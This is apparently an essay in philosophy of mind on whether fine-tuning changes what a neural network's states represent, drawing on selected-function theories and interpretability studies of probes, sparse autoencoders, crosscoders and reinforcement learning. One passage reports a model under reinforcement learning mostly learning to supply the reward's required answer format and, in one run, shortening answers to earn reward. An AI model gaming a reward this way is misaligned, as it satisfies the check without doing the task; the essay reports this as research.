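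This defends the possibility of conflict well, but it doesn't show that old functions always survive. In the drug user's brain, one function came from evolution and the other from learning, and learning doesn't undo evolution. But the bank's two rounds of training are the same kind of process acting on the same weights, and the second can undo what the first did. Garson's later summary of selected functions also includes the word "recently", which would mean that old and new functions coexist only while something still maintains both.

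### Useful traits that selection has left alone

Schwartz objects that a trait can be useful without any recent selection for it. Selection requires hereditary variation that affects survival or reproduction. If every member of a species has had equally good feathers for a long time, there has been no recent selection for feathers. Under the modern-history theory, feathers would then have no function, although the birds couldn't fly without them.

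This may be common for the most useful traits, because selection can favour genes that protect a vital trait from the effects of mutation. In an experiment Schwartz cites, researchers introduced random genetic changes into fruit flies, and the traits that mattered more to the flies' success varied less.

Even where there is variation, selection may remove variants that perform a function badly because of some other defect. Suppose some birds hatch with feathers that are poor for both flying and keeping warm. If those birds die of cold in the nest, selection has maintained good feathers for warmth and not for flight. Similarly, researchers studying a gene called *Syk* expected mice without it to have defective immune cells, but most of the mice died before or soon after birth, apparently because blood vessels also need the gene to develop. Selection may therefore preserve the gene for its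 effect on blood vessels, however much it also helps the immune system.

Schwartz concludes that if functions require recent selection, biologists can hardly ever be confident that the function of the heart is to pump blood. Godfrey-Smith had anticipated and accepted this risk, writing that if traits persist mostly through inertia, many claims about functions are false. Griffiths instead allowed selection to count if it would have happened had mutations occurred at the expected rate.

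Schwartz's own solution, the "continuing usefulness" account, separates two conditions that the modern-history theory combines. On this account, a trait has a function F if selection favoured it for doing F at some point, perhaps long ago, and doing F has recently made an important contribution to survival and reproduction. Feathers meet both conditions even if none have varied for a million years, but the eyes of naked mole rats meet only the first.

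Buller goes further and does not require selection for the trait. On his "weak" theory, a hereditary trait has a function if it helped its bearers' ancestors to survive and reproduce, and so helped to bring about its own reproduction. Variation must be possible, but it need not have occurred. Brunet (2021), by contrast, argues that maintenance alone is too permissive a condition, because some traits arise by chance and then become harmful to lose. He also requires a history of positive selection for the effect.

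### A weight that doesn't move

We can test these replies with simple arithmetic about training. Suppose the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is (w − 1)², where w is a single weight. The gradient, or slope of the loss, is 2(w − 1), and each training step moves the weight against it. At w = 1 the gradient is zero, so the weight stays put.

Suppose the network has another weight, v, that doesn't affect the loss on the fine-tuning data, so its gradient is zero whatever its value. If both weights are 1 when fine-tuning begins, neither changes, and a log of every change to the network would not distinguish them.

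If both weights are now moved to 1.1, the gradient for w becomes 0.2. If each step moves a weight by a tenth of its gradient, w falls to 1.08 after one step and to about 1.01 after ten, while v stays at 1.1. Training would restore w because the network needs it to be near 1, but v could have any value. So w is like a vital trait that happens not to have varied, and v is like a trait that has become useless but hasn't yet wasted away.

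If the modern-history theory requires actual correction during fine-tuning, neither of the two weights gets a recent function. It is hard to accept that a weight would lose its function because the first training had set it perfectly, while a badly set weight that needed correcting would have one. Accepting the risk, as Godfrey-Smith did, does not help here, because we know exactly what w does.

Griffiths's reply handles this case better, since training would have pushed w back if anything had disturbed it. Shea's complaint that there would be too many forward-looking functions has less force here, because the fine-tuning data are recorded and anyone can compute what a small change to w would have done on exactly those data. But selected functions were supposed to explain why a trait is still there, and a push that never happened doesn't explain why w is still 1. The first training explains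 that, together with the fact that nothing has disturbed the weight since.

Schwartz's account gives w a function even if fine-tuning never adjusts it. The first round of training set w to 1 because of what it does, and w has contributed to correct outputs throughout fine-tuning. The account also covers weights that engineers freeze so that training cannot change them. But networks don't survive and reproduce, so someone has to define usefulness for them. It could mean low loss on the training data or good performance in the bank's daily work, and a network can have one without the other.

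Buller's weak theory would also give a function to a weight that happened to be 1 before any training and was useful at that value from the beginning, as long as the theory counts carrying a weight over from step to step as a kind of inheritance. Brunet would presumably not give that weight a function, because selection never favoured its value. The disagreement matters little for R, because the bank's first training did shape R for fraud.

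In practice, few weights stay exactly constant during training. Training usually computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples, so even a well-set weight keeps moving slightly away from its value and back. Many engineers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Suppose decay removes 0.0001 of a weight's value per step. An ignored weight then keeps about 90 per cent of its value after 1,000 steps and about 37 per cent after 10,000, dwindling as a vestigial trait would. The weight w instead settles at about 0.9995, where decay removes about 0.0001 at each step and the gradient restores the same amount. With decay, then, w does undergo recent maintenance, and Schwartz's objection loses most of its force for any weight that the model uses on the training data and the engineers haven't frozen.

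Decay also provides a rough counterpart to Griffiths's definition of "recently". At this rate, the period would be roughly 10,000 steps, because an unused weight would have shrunk noticeably by then. Short fine-tuning runs end well before that, so they would leave the old function in place even if nothing in the new data used it.

### The bank's sorter again

The bank's second round of training, for distressed customers, gives R a second output in case A, retunes R towards distress in case B and never activates R in case C.

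In cases A and B, the answer can depend on whether fine-tuning still counts errors at the fraud desk. It would if the bank mixed old examples, with their old labels, in with the new ones. If the new messages have labels only for the human agent, R's connection to the fraud desk is in the same position as the weight v. In the table, "ignored" means that fine-tuning doesn't count errors at the fraud desk. The entries give what R is about after enough fine-tuning that the first training is no longer recent.

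| Theory | Case A, old use rewarded | Case A, old use ignored | Case B, old use ignored | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original history | Fraud | Fraud | Fraud | Fraud |
| Selection at any time | Fraud and distress | Fraud and distress | Fraud and distress | Fraud |
| Modern or very modern history | Fraud and distress | Distress | Distress | Nothing |
| Continuing usefulness | Fraud and distress | Fraud and distress, if R still catches fraud in daily use | Distress, and fraud if R still helps to catch it | Fraud, if R still catches it in daily use |
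| Forward-looking | Fraud and distress | Distress | Distress | Nothing, relative to the new data |

The modern and very modern theories share a row because training is the only relevant history the network has. Shea's definition doesn't include a time limit, and if he intends none, his view belongs in the row above. On his theory, content also depends on which correlations explain the system's success. In case A, R's correlation with fraud explains why the fraud desk gets the right messages, and its correlation with distress explains why the human agent does, so it is more plausible that R has two contents than one.

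The last row covers forward-looking theories. Bigelow and Pargetter's *Functions* (1987) gives a well-known version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* calls a propensity theory. Buckner's own theory does not cover the bank's network, which learns from supplied labels. In case C, further training on the new messages would never correct R, so it would give R no content. If the bank went back to its original mail, R would be about fraud again.

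The strangest result is in the third column. R responds to exactly the same messages as before and still sends them to the fraud desk. Yet according to the recent-history theories, its content has changed from fraud to distress, and its errors have risen from 100 in 1,000 to 400, only because the bank stopped checking one of its outputs. If nine in ten of R's alarms are still real frauds, it seems wrong to deny that R is about fraud. The continuing-usefulness account gives the better answer in this case.

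Schwartz's mice suggest that in case A, even with the old use ignored, training may preserve R's sensitivity to fraud reports, because changing R's inputs would also spoil the distress output. The new data would then maintain R's fraud detection for its effect on the distress output, as selection may maintain *Syk* for the sake of blood vessels. An engineer who found the fraud detection intact after 50,000 steps would be wrong to conclude that the new data had maintained it for detecting fraud.

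Case B is easier. The original-history view implies that R is a ruined fraud detector, just as it implies that the appendix is a ruined digestive organ. A bank that wanted to repair the fraud desk might well describe R that way, but the description doesn't explain why R now responds as it does. R's connections have their present values because those values helped to pick out distressed customers.

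In case C, R goes through ten more rounds of training that never activate it. On the recent-history theories, R would then no longer be about fraud, even though nothing about R had changed. On the continuing-usefulness account, the answer depends on what happens outside training. If customers still report fraud and R still sends those reports to the right desk, R is still about fraud. If the bank has moved all fraud reports to another system, R is a leftover with no current use. The original description of case C ruled out weight decay, which would also shrink R's connections. Suppose R sends a signal of 1 to the fraud desk through a weight of 1, and the desk gets a message whenever the total is at least 0.5. After about 6,930 steps, the weight would fall below 0.5 and the desk would receive nothing.

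### How much of the old use the new data reward

Fine-tuning data can also penalise an old use. The bank might decide that distressed customers who report fraud should go to the human agent instead of the fraud desk. The correct signal at the fraud desk is now 0 for those messages, so the loss on R's connection is w² and the gradient is 2w. With the same step size as before, each such message shrinks the weight by a fifth, to about 0.11 after ten messages. Decay alone would take more than 22,000 steps to shrink it that far.

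Fine-tuning can reward the old use to different degrees. Suppose, for simplicity, that R is active only on fraud reports, that each training step uses one message, and that decay removes a fraction 0.0001 of the weight at every step. If a fraction p of the fine-tuning messages are fraud reports with their old labels, the gradient adds on average 0.2p(1 − w) per step and decay removes 0.0001w. On average, the weight settles where these are equal, at w = 0.2p / (0.2p + 0.0001).

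If one message in 100 is an old fraud report, the weight settles at about 0.95. With one in 1,000 it settles at about 0.67, and with one in 10,000 at about 0.17. If the desk needs a signal of 0.5, the old use survives as long as at least one message in 2,000 is an old fraud report. That threshold depends on the rate of decay and the size of the steps, and nothing in the theories of function corresponds to it. Shea allows for this, since he holds that stabilisation comes in degrees and that a weakly stabilised function explains less. On any theory that counts recent history, a bank that wanted R to stay about fraud would need to keep only a small share of its old fraud reports in the new training data.

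## What does fine-tuning change inside a network?

We know which messages activate R in the bank's network before and after the second training because we made up the example. Researchers studying a real network have to find this out. They pick out a unit or direction in the original network, look for its counterpart after fine-tuning, and try to tell whether it has a new use, new content or no role.

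### Four tests

The most direct test is to run the same messages through both networks and compare the ones that activate R. The two lists match in case A but differ in case B, because fraud reports have fallen from 900 in every 1,000 activations to 500. But a different list does not prove that R's content has changed. If extra training raised fraud reports from 900 to 980 in every 1,000 activations, the list would change only because R had become better at detecting fraud.

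Researchers can also hold R at zero (ablation) or increase its activity (steering) and see how the output changes. If increasing R's activity makes the new network, but not the old one, send messages to a human agent, fine-tuning has given R a new use. This doesn't show whether R's content has changed too.

Another test uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to detect some property, such as whether a message reports fraud. A probe is often just a weighted sum of those activations. If a probe trained before fine-tuning still works afterward, the network encodes fraud in the same way as before. A new probe trained after fine-tuning can show that the information is still there, but not that the same activations carry it. For example, if fine-tuning moved the fraud signal from unit 7 to unit 12, a new probe would learn to read unit 12 and work as well as before,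 while the old probe would fail.

The last test is to retrain the fine-tuned network on its original task and see how quickly the old behaviour returns. If it returns in a hundred steps and a network never trained on that task needs thousands, fine-tuning probably left most of the old machinery in place. The comparison is needed because a well-trained network may learn almost anything quickly. We would expect fast recovery in cases A and C, but it could also happen in case B if fine-tuning had retuned R by changing only a few weights.

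No experiment described below applied all four tests to the same feature, so many of the results have more than one explanation.

### Small changes to old abilities

Early studies looked at BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained mainly to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT separately on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, and marking the grammatical links between words. They then trained probes on the original model and on each fine-tuned version to detect eight kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and which words refer to the same thing.

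The probes did almost as well after fine-tuning. The score for parts of speech was 97.5 out of 100 for the original and fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The largest drop in the 24 comparisons was 2.9 points, whereas a BERT with random weights lost 6 to 41. The researchers also compared which words each version represented as similar, and found that the first two tasks had changed mainly the top few of BERT's 12 layers, while the grammar task had changed the layers from about the fifth upwards. The probe results show that fine-tuning did not erase the linguistic information, but they don't show whether it moved, because the researchers trained new probes for every version.

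In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, a task simple enough that they could say exactly what the network had learned. In one version, 999 of every 1,000 counting examples had *a* as the letter to count. They then fine-tuned the network to count *b*, and in some runs every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. In those runs, the network could get the right answer either by learning to count *b*s or by still counting *a*s and adding one.

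The evidence suggests that the network learned the shortcut. It did badly on strings without this regularity. When the researchers removed between 5 and 15 neurons, it counted *a*s well again but did worse on *b*s. Probes could still read the number of *a*s from its activations. The researchers call the small added change a wrapper because it surrounds an old ability without altering it.

This is a very clear example of a new use. In the fine-tuning data, the internal count of *a*s correlated perfectly with the number of *b*s, so that data alone could not show which of the two the state represented. In strings with different numbers of the two letters, the state still followed the number of *a*s.

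Jain and colleagues also retrained their networks on the original task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. If pretraining had included plenty of examples about *b*, a network fine-tuned for 10,000 steps could count *a*s again after 100 to 1,000 steps. If pretraining had included hardly any, it needed about 3,000. A comparison network that had originally learned to count *b*s needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only with a higher learning rate, which means larger adjustments at each step. So the network that had used the shortcut needed only about a third fewer steps than the comparison network.

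The researchers repeated the test with models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists and then reversed the training. After 30 steps, between 44 and 88 per cent of the stories had twists, compared with 31 per cent for a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. However, some of the fine-tuned models had not fully stopped writing twists before the reversal, and one still included them in 69 per cent of its stories.

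But when the learning rate was a tenth of the one in pretraining, instead of a hundredth, some probes could no longer read the old count as well. A hand-built network attended to different letters after fine-tuning at this higher rate on strings without the shortcut. So the learning rate helps determine whether fine-tuning adds to an old ability or changes it.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a full-sized language model, Meta's Llama-7B. They gave it sentences saying which of seven boxes each object was in, then asked what a particular box contained. Llama-7B answered correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, one by the researchers and one by others, answered correctly 82 per cent of the time, although the task involved no arithmetic.

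The researchers looked for the parts of Llama-7B responsible for this ability and found 72 attention heads. Attention heads carry information from one place in a text to another. These 72 could do the task as well as the whole model when the other heads supplied only their average output. Some locate the right box, others pass on its position in the text, and others fetch the object at that position. The same 72 heads, without adjustment, reached 73 and 72 per cent in the two arithmetic models, and each group did the same job there. Fine-tuning had also brought new heads into the mechanism, which had about 175 heads in the arithmetic models, including roughly the original 72.

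Prakash and colleagues then copied the output of particular heads from an arithmetic model into Llama-7B while both processed the same text. Copying the output of the fetching heads was enough to raise Llama-7B's performance to the arithmetic models' level. This is close to testing an old probe on the fine-tuned model, because the rest of Llama-7B had to use the arithmetic model's signals. If fine-tuning had changed how those heads encode an object, Llama-7B could not have used their output.

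That result is good evidence that the code stayed the same, but only for one task, where nothing in the fine-tuning data favored changing it. Prakash and colleagues also cite a less reassuring 2022 finding by Ananya Kumar and colleagues that fine-tuning can destroy a model's knowledge about inputs unlike those in the new data.

### Reading a new model with an old dictionary

A researcher has to decide in advance what a probe will look for, but a sparse autoencoder finds candidate features by itself. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite each of the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. Each dictionary entry has a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the input and is usually zero. Researchers label an entry by looking at the texts that activate it. If they train a dictionary on one model and then use it to read a fine-tuned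 version, each entry works like a probe trained before the fine-tuning.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, did this with Gemma 3 1B, a small Google language model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Chopra fine-tuned four copies, each on a different task, and compared activations before and after using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The table gives the final similarities at an early and a late layer, out of 26, for both the raw activations and the strengths of about 262,000 dictionary entries.

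| Task | Training examples | Layer 7, raw | Layer 7, dictionary | Layer 22, raw | Layer 22, dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School maths problems | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

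Chopra concludes that the meaning of the activations changes substantially even though the raw activations stay stable. The columns differ strikingly, but both measures can be misleading.

The raw similarities may make the change look too small. A similarity of 0.96 is an angle of about 16 degrees, and if the two vectors are equally long, their difference is 28 per cent as long as either. Activations in language models also often have a large component that hardly varies between inputs. Suppose this component has length 5 and the varying part has length 1, at right angles to it. If fine-tuning replaced the varying part with an unrelated one of the same length, the similarity would still be 25/26, or about 0.96, even though everything that distinguished one input from another had changed.

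The dictionary may make the change look bigger than it is. In the kind Chopra used, an entry's strength is zero unless its signal passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1. Before fine-tuning, four entries have signals of 1.1 and two have signals of 0.95. Afterwards, two of the four have fallen to 0.95 and the two weaker ones have risen to 1.1. No signal has moved by more than 0.15, and the similarity between the two sets of signals is 0.99. But two of the four active entries are different, so the similarity between the two sets of strengths is only 0.5.

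Some of Chopra's results suggest that such threshold effects matter. More than half of the fall to 0.557 happened within the first 400 examples, as we would expect if a small early shift pushed many borderline entries across their thresholds. Chopra also nudged the original activations in the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved them, and recorded which entries switched on or off. Many of those that switched had labels unrelated to the task. At layer 22 of the tool-calling model, these unrelated entries made up 42.5 per cent of the switches with the smallest dictionary and 12 per cent with the largest, so much of the apparent damage to unrelated features came from the coarseness of the dictionary.

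Threshold effects are not the whole explanation. At layer 22, the tool-calling model's raw activations changed slightly more than the refusal model's (a similarity of 0.976 against 0.980), yet its dictionary similarity fell much less, to 0.873 against 0.707. Chopra tested each model on text from its own task, which may account for part of this, but the direction of the change probably matters as well as its size. Adding random noise of the same size to the original activations would test this. If the dictionary similarity stayed well above 0.557, fine-tuning would have moved the activations in directions to which the dictionary is particularly sensitive.

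Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) report something close to this check in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. CLIP is a model that learned to match images with their captions, and they fine-tuned it to sort images into categories. In one version they penalised any change in the model's final activations. An overall measure of similarity between the old and new activations came to 1.00, and the old dictionary described the new activations almost as well as the old ones. Even so, only 67 per cent of the features active in the old model were still active. Their dictionary keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each image, so a small shift can replace a feature just above the cut-off with one just below it. Morelli and colleagues take the result to show that the model had adapted which features it used. They may also be right, but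 losing a third of the active features when the activations have hardly moved is not good evidence about content by itself.

With ordinary fine-tuning, without the penalty, the overall similarity fell to 0.40, only 19 per cent of the features survived, and the old dictionary described the new activations worse than using no dictionary at all. A borderline effect could not explain this. CLIP most likely differed from the language models because its new training no longer rewarded matching images with captions, which left much of the old code free to change in any way, like the ignored weight v. A language model that learns from example answers is still predicting text, which keeps much of its old code in use.

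CLIP did not need to lose those features to learn the new task. Morelli and colleagues also tried penalising the model whenever it activated dictionary features that had been inactive for the same image before fine-tuning. This forced it to classify images mostly by strengthening some old features and weakening others. For example, it could give more weight to a fire engine's ladder and less to its red paint. The method matched or beat the best existing ones for keeping a model reliable on unfamiliar images.

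### One dictionary for two models

A dictionary learned only from the original, or base, model cannot contain a feature that first appeared during fine-tuning. In 2024, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, which avoids this problem by learning a single dictionary for both models. For a given input, each entry has one strength shared by both models, but it has a separate direction in each. If an entry's direction in the base model has length zero, the entry plays no part there and seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model. Lindsey and colleagues found a distinct group of such entries, which looked like concepts that fine-tuning had created.

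*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and the version Google fine-tuned for conversation, and showed that most of the apparently new entries were artifacts of the method. To keep the dictionary simple, the crosscoder's training penalizes each entry in proportion to its strength multiplied by the combined length of its two directions, which can go wrong in two ways.

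A crosscoder's sparsity penalty can hide a concept that is weak in the base model. Suppose a concept contributes an amount B to the base model's activations, and the crosscoder represents it with an amount D. Ignoring everything else, training minimises (B − D)² + λD, where λ sets the size of the penalty. The minimum is at D = B − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a concept that contributes 2 in the chat model is represented as 1.5, while the same concept contributing 0.4 in the base model is represented as 0. The concept then looks new in the chat model, although the base model already had it.

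The crosscoder can also split one concept into two entries, because the penalty doesn't favor a single shared entry. If a concept has a direction of length 1 in both models, a shared entry adds a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 for each unit of strength. Two separate entries with that direction, one for the base model alone and one for the chat model alone, add the same total. Minder and colleagues found pairs of entries that pointed in exactly the same direction, where one seemed to belong only to the base model and the other only to the chat model.

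They fixed most of this by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest entries in each batch of text. The corrected crosscoder still found entries that are specific to the chat model. One is active when a user states something false, and several are active for different kinds of request that the model refuses. Another responds much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?". About 40 per cent of the chat-specific entries are active mainly at the markers that divide a conversation into turns. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), on detecting the effects of narrow fine-tuning, uses the same rule for the reasons Minder and colleagues give.

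These entries help to cause the chat model's behaviour. The researchers took the half of the candidate entries that looked most specific to the chat model, added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. This closed 50 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions for the first few words of a reply. Adding the other half closed only 6 per cent. Using the whole dictionary closed 78 per cent over the first few words but only 59 per cent over full replies, so the crosscoder missed much of what fine-tuning had done.

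For our question, a more serious problem is that both models share each entry's strength, so a crosscoder cannot represent one direction that responds to different things in the two models. If it were used to compare the bank's networks in case B, it would probably produce an entry for fraud that only the old network has and an entry for distress that only the new one has. Fine-tuning would appear to have deleted one feature and created another, when it had actually retuned a single unit. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell a new feature from an old one that is now active at different times. Like most earlier researchers, they suspect that fine-tuning mainly adjusts what is already there. They cite, among other evidence, Zhou and Srikumar's 2021 finding that the weights of fine-tuned models stay close to where they started.

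### Learning from rewards

The studies so far mostly used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of the desired output. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. This is closer to how Dretske's rat learned to press the lever.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same base models and the same mathematical data. Supervised fine-tuning used complete worked solutions from another model, while reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers. The two methods had very different effects outside mathematics. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 77.6 per cent of a set of common-sense questions correctly before training, 76.1 per cent after reinforcement learning and 30.1 per cent after supervised fine-tuning.

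Their crosscoders showed that the old and new models shared most features in both cases. Supervised fine-tuning seemed to add and remove many features, and reinforcement learning far fewer. However, these crosscoders used the penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise. The penalty affects both comparisons, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference between them. But the count of new features is unreliable, because it would include every weak feature that supervised fine-tuning had greatly strengthened. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), which used a dictionary instead of a crosscoder, reports that supervised fine-tuning of the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of features.

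Shi and colleagues also found small groups of features, 50 in one model and 16 in another, that seemed to control the wider improvement from reinforcement learning. They tested these features on questions that the trained model had answered correctly and the base model had not. Switching off the 50 features made the trained model get 46 per cent of one set of these questions wrong, and setting them to a high value made the base model get 36 per cent of the same set right. But because the questions were chosen this way, any interference could only push the figures in the expected direction. A model guessing at random would get 25 per cent of questions right if each had four possible answers. Running the same test on randomly chosen features would make the size of the effect clearer.

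In a more detailed study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, saving 13 checkpoints along the way. They then built a single dictionary of features from the activations of all the checkpoints, so that each feature had the same direction at every stage. Most of the change was in about ten features, and it was largest near the model's output. The features that became more active respond to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of reasoning steps, while those that became less active respond to details such as the people and units in the problem.

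The reward required a correct answer inside a particular wrapper, such as a pair of tags, and the model mostly learned to supply the wrapper. The share of its answers with the wrapper rose from 9 to 53 per cent. Accuracy rose from 5 to 17.5 per cent when the wrapper was required, but only from 27.5 to 30.8 per cent when the researchers ignored the format. Steering the original model with the features that reinforcement learning had strengthened produced about the same result without any training. The researchers also found 29 problems that a related model solved only after reinforcement learning. Given 64 attempts at each, the version from before reinforcement learning solved every one at least once.

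So far, training seems to have made existing features more active. When the researchers continued training for another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30 to 41 per cent, so the model also got better at mathematics. Removing a group of arithmetic features from a trained model cut its accuracy on school maths problems from 36 to 24 per cent, while removing a group of formatting features changed it by less than one point. But turning on the arithmetic features in the original model recovered only about 6 of the roughly 34 points gained through training. In the original model, these features fade while it writes out a solution, whereas after reinforcement learning they stay active. Training may have changed when they are active and for how long, without changing their effect.

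The dictionary used by Du and colleagues left about 52 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained, so their conclusion that the change is small covers only what the dictionary could describe. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that such training reorganises a model globally. Its method treats a model's reasoning as a series of switches between a few internal modes. In models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, training made the pattern of switches more differentiated, and transplanting that pattern into base models improved their answers to hard problems. Both findings can be right, because a model can go through the same features in a different order.

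### The three cases in real networks

Real networks rarely match case C exactly, because the weights that serve one feature usually serve many others. Fine-tuning can therefore disturb a feature that the new data don't involve. Chopra found that features labelled as related to computer code were among those that switched most, even when the training tasks contained no code. The counts are small, at 4 features out of 10 for the sentence task and 5 out of 20 for the maths task. Chopra looked at text from the tasks themselves, so these features must have been active, or nearly so, on text without code. This casts some doubt on their labels.

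Still, much of what the new data don't cover does seem to stay the same. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed BERT's activations less for sentences unlike those in the new data. In one run by Du and colleagues, the model learned to earn the reward by giving only the answer, and its responses to the training problems shrank from 205 word fragments to 9. It still wrote solutions of normal length for problems from other collections.

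These studies found no clear instance of case B, in which a single direction is active for one property before fine-tuning and for a different property afterwards. This is partly because the methods are bad at detecting it. Crosscoders would split such a direction into two entries. A fixed dictionary would show an old entry that is active on new texts, but neither Chopra nor Du and colleagues compare the texts that activate each entry before and after training. They report how much the entries changed overall or which texts activate them in one version of the model. Content change seems most likely in CLIP, where ordinary fine-tuning replaced four fifths of the active features. But when so many features have changed, there may be no fact about which new direction is the old one retuned, and the change may be closer to replacement.

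The best evidence concerns case A and comes from the network that counted *a*s to report *b*s, and from a much larger model. Models trained in reasoning often backtrack, meaning they stop partway through a solution and try a different approach, typically after writing "Wait". Base models hardly do this. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning.

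They collected 300 of the reasoning model's solutions and had another model, GPT-4o, mark where the reasoning model backtracked. They then ran the same solutions through the base model, averaged its activations about 8 to 13 word fragments before each backtrack, and subtracted its average activation elsewhere. The difference is a direction that separates the moments before backtracking from other moments. The fine-tuned model contributed only the text of the solutions.

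Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made the model backtrack far more often, but the base model did not backtrack at all when the direction was added to its activations. A second direction, computed from the reasoning model's own activations, had a cosine similarity of 0.74 to the first and worked about equally well. Adding random noise or the model's average activation had much less effect. The direction did not point towards "Wait" or similar words in the model's vocabulary, so it was not simply making that word more likely.

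So a direction that was already in the base model drives a new behaviour after fine-tuning, much as in Dretske's recruitment. It is harder to say whether the direction kept its content, because nobody knows what it represented before fine-tuning. Ward and colleagues conjecture that it represents something more abstract than backtracking, and that the two models use it differently. It might be something like doubt about the last step. But the direction is present to some degree in most of the text, including places where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals that work together.

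They also tested only one pair of models. Suppose someone extended their work by listing every passage that activates the direction in each model, and the two lists matched. This would show that fine-tuning hadn't changed what activates the direction. But people who agreed on both lists could still disagree about whether the direction stands for doubt, for the end of a line of thought, or for whatever makes it worth starting again.

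## Does fine-tuning change what a language model's states are about?

Theories of content address whether a direction stands for doubt or for the end of a line of thought. The question is harder for language models than for the bank's sorter, because a pretrained model has learned only from text. Its states might be about weather and capital cities, or only about words and the order they tend to come in. If they are only about words after pretraining, fine-tuning might make them about other things for the first time.

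### Rewarding accurate answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, start from an older puzzle by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The dictionary defines each unfamiliar symbol with other unfamiliar symbols, so the learner never connects any of them to a dog or a tree. A language model works with vectors, which are lists of numbers, but it too seems to have only text to go on. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether its states could still be about dogs and trees, regardless of how its users interpret them.

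They draw two conditions from theories of selected function. A state must carry information about a thing, and selection or learning must have favoured the state because it carries that information. A model trained on text can meet the first condition, because the people who wrote the text interacted with the things they wrote about. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, criticises their overall argument but accepts this point. He notes that his own connection with Aristotle comes entirely from texts and testimony, and he can still talk about Aristotle.

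The condition about selection is harder to meet. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next word, whether or not the text is true. Developers then usually tune the model on human preferences, by having people compare two answers to the same question and making answers like the preferred one more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when people are asked to judge accuracy, among other things, success in training depends on how the world is. If a state helps to produce accurate answers because it carries information about their subject, it gains the function of carrying that information.

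One method they discuss, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and a rater prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney". The original model gives Canberra a probability of 0.4 and Sydney 0.5, perhaps because people write more about Sydney. Let a be the current probability of the preferred answer divided by its original probability, and b the same ratio for the rejected answer. In its simplest form, the loss for this pair is −ln(a/(a + b)).

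Before tuning, a and b are both 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the probability of Canberra to 0.8 and lowers that of Sydney to 0.1, a is 2, b is 0.2 and the loss is about 0.10. A network gives each answer a score and then turns the scores into probabilities. DPO pushes the two scores apart with a strength of b/(a + b), which falls from 0.5 to 0.09 as the model moves away from its starting point. This weakening helps keep the model from drifting so far that it loses its fluency.

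Weights that are already well set pose a problem for theories of recent selection, because they never move in training and so seem to gain no recent function. This problem hardly arises with DPO, which still selects a state for accuracy even if that state already favoured accurate answers. If the original model gave Canberra a probability of 0.99, next-word training on the right answer would push its score up by only 0.01, because the push is one minus the probability. DPO would still start with a push of 0.5, because its loss depends only on changes from the original model.

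On this account, the tuned model need not be very accurate. If it answers "Sydney", the states that should have tracked the capital have failed at their function, as a diseased kidney fails at filtering. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training for helpfulness and harmlessness may give states similar functions, since directions for resetting a router, for example, are helpful only if they reset the router. But they regard training for accuracy as the clearest case, and they claim that it gives states these functions only for subjects on which the tuning emphasised accuracy.

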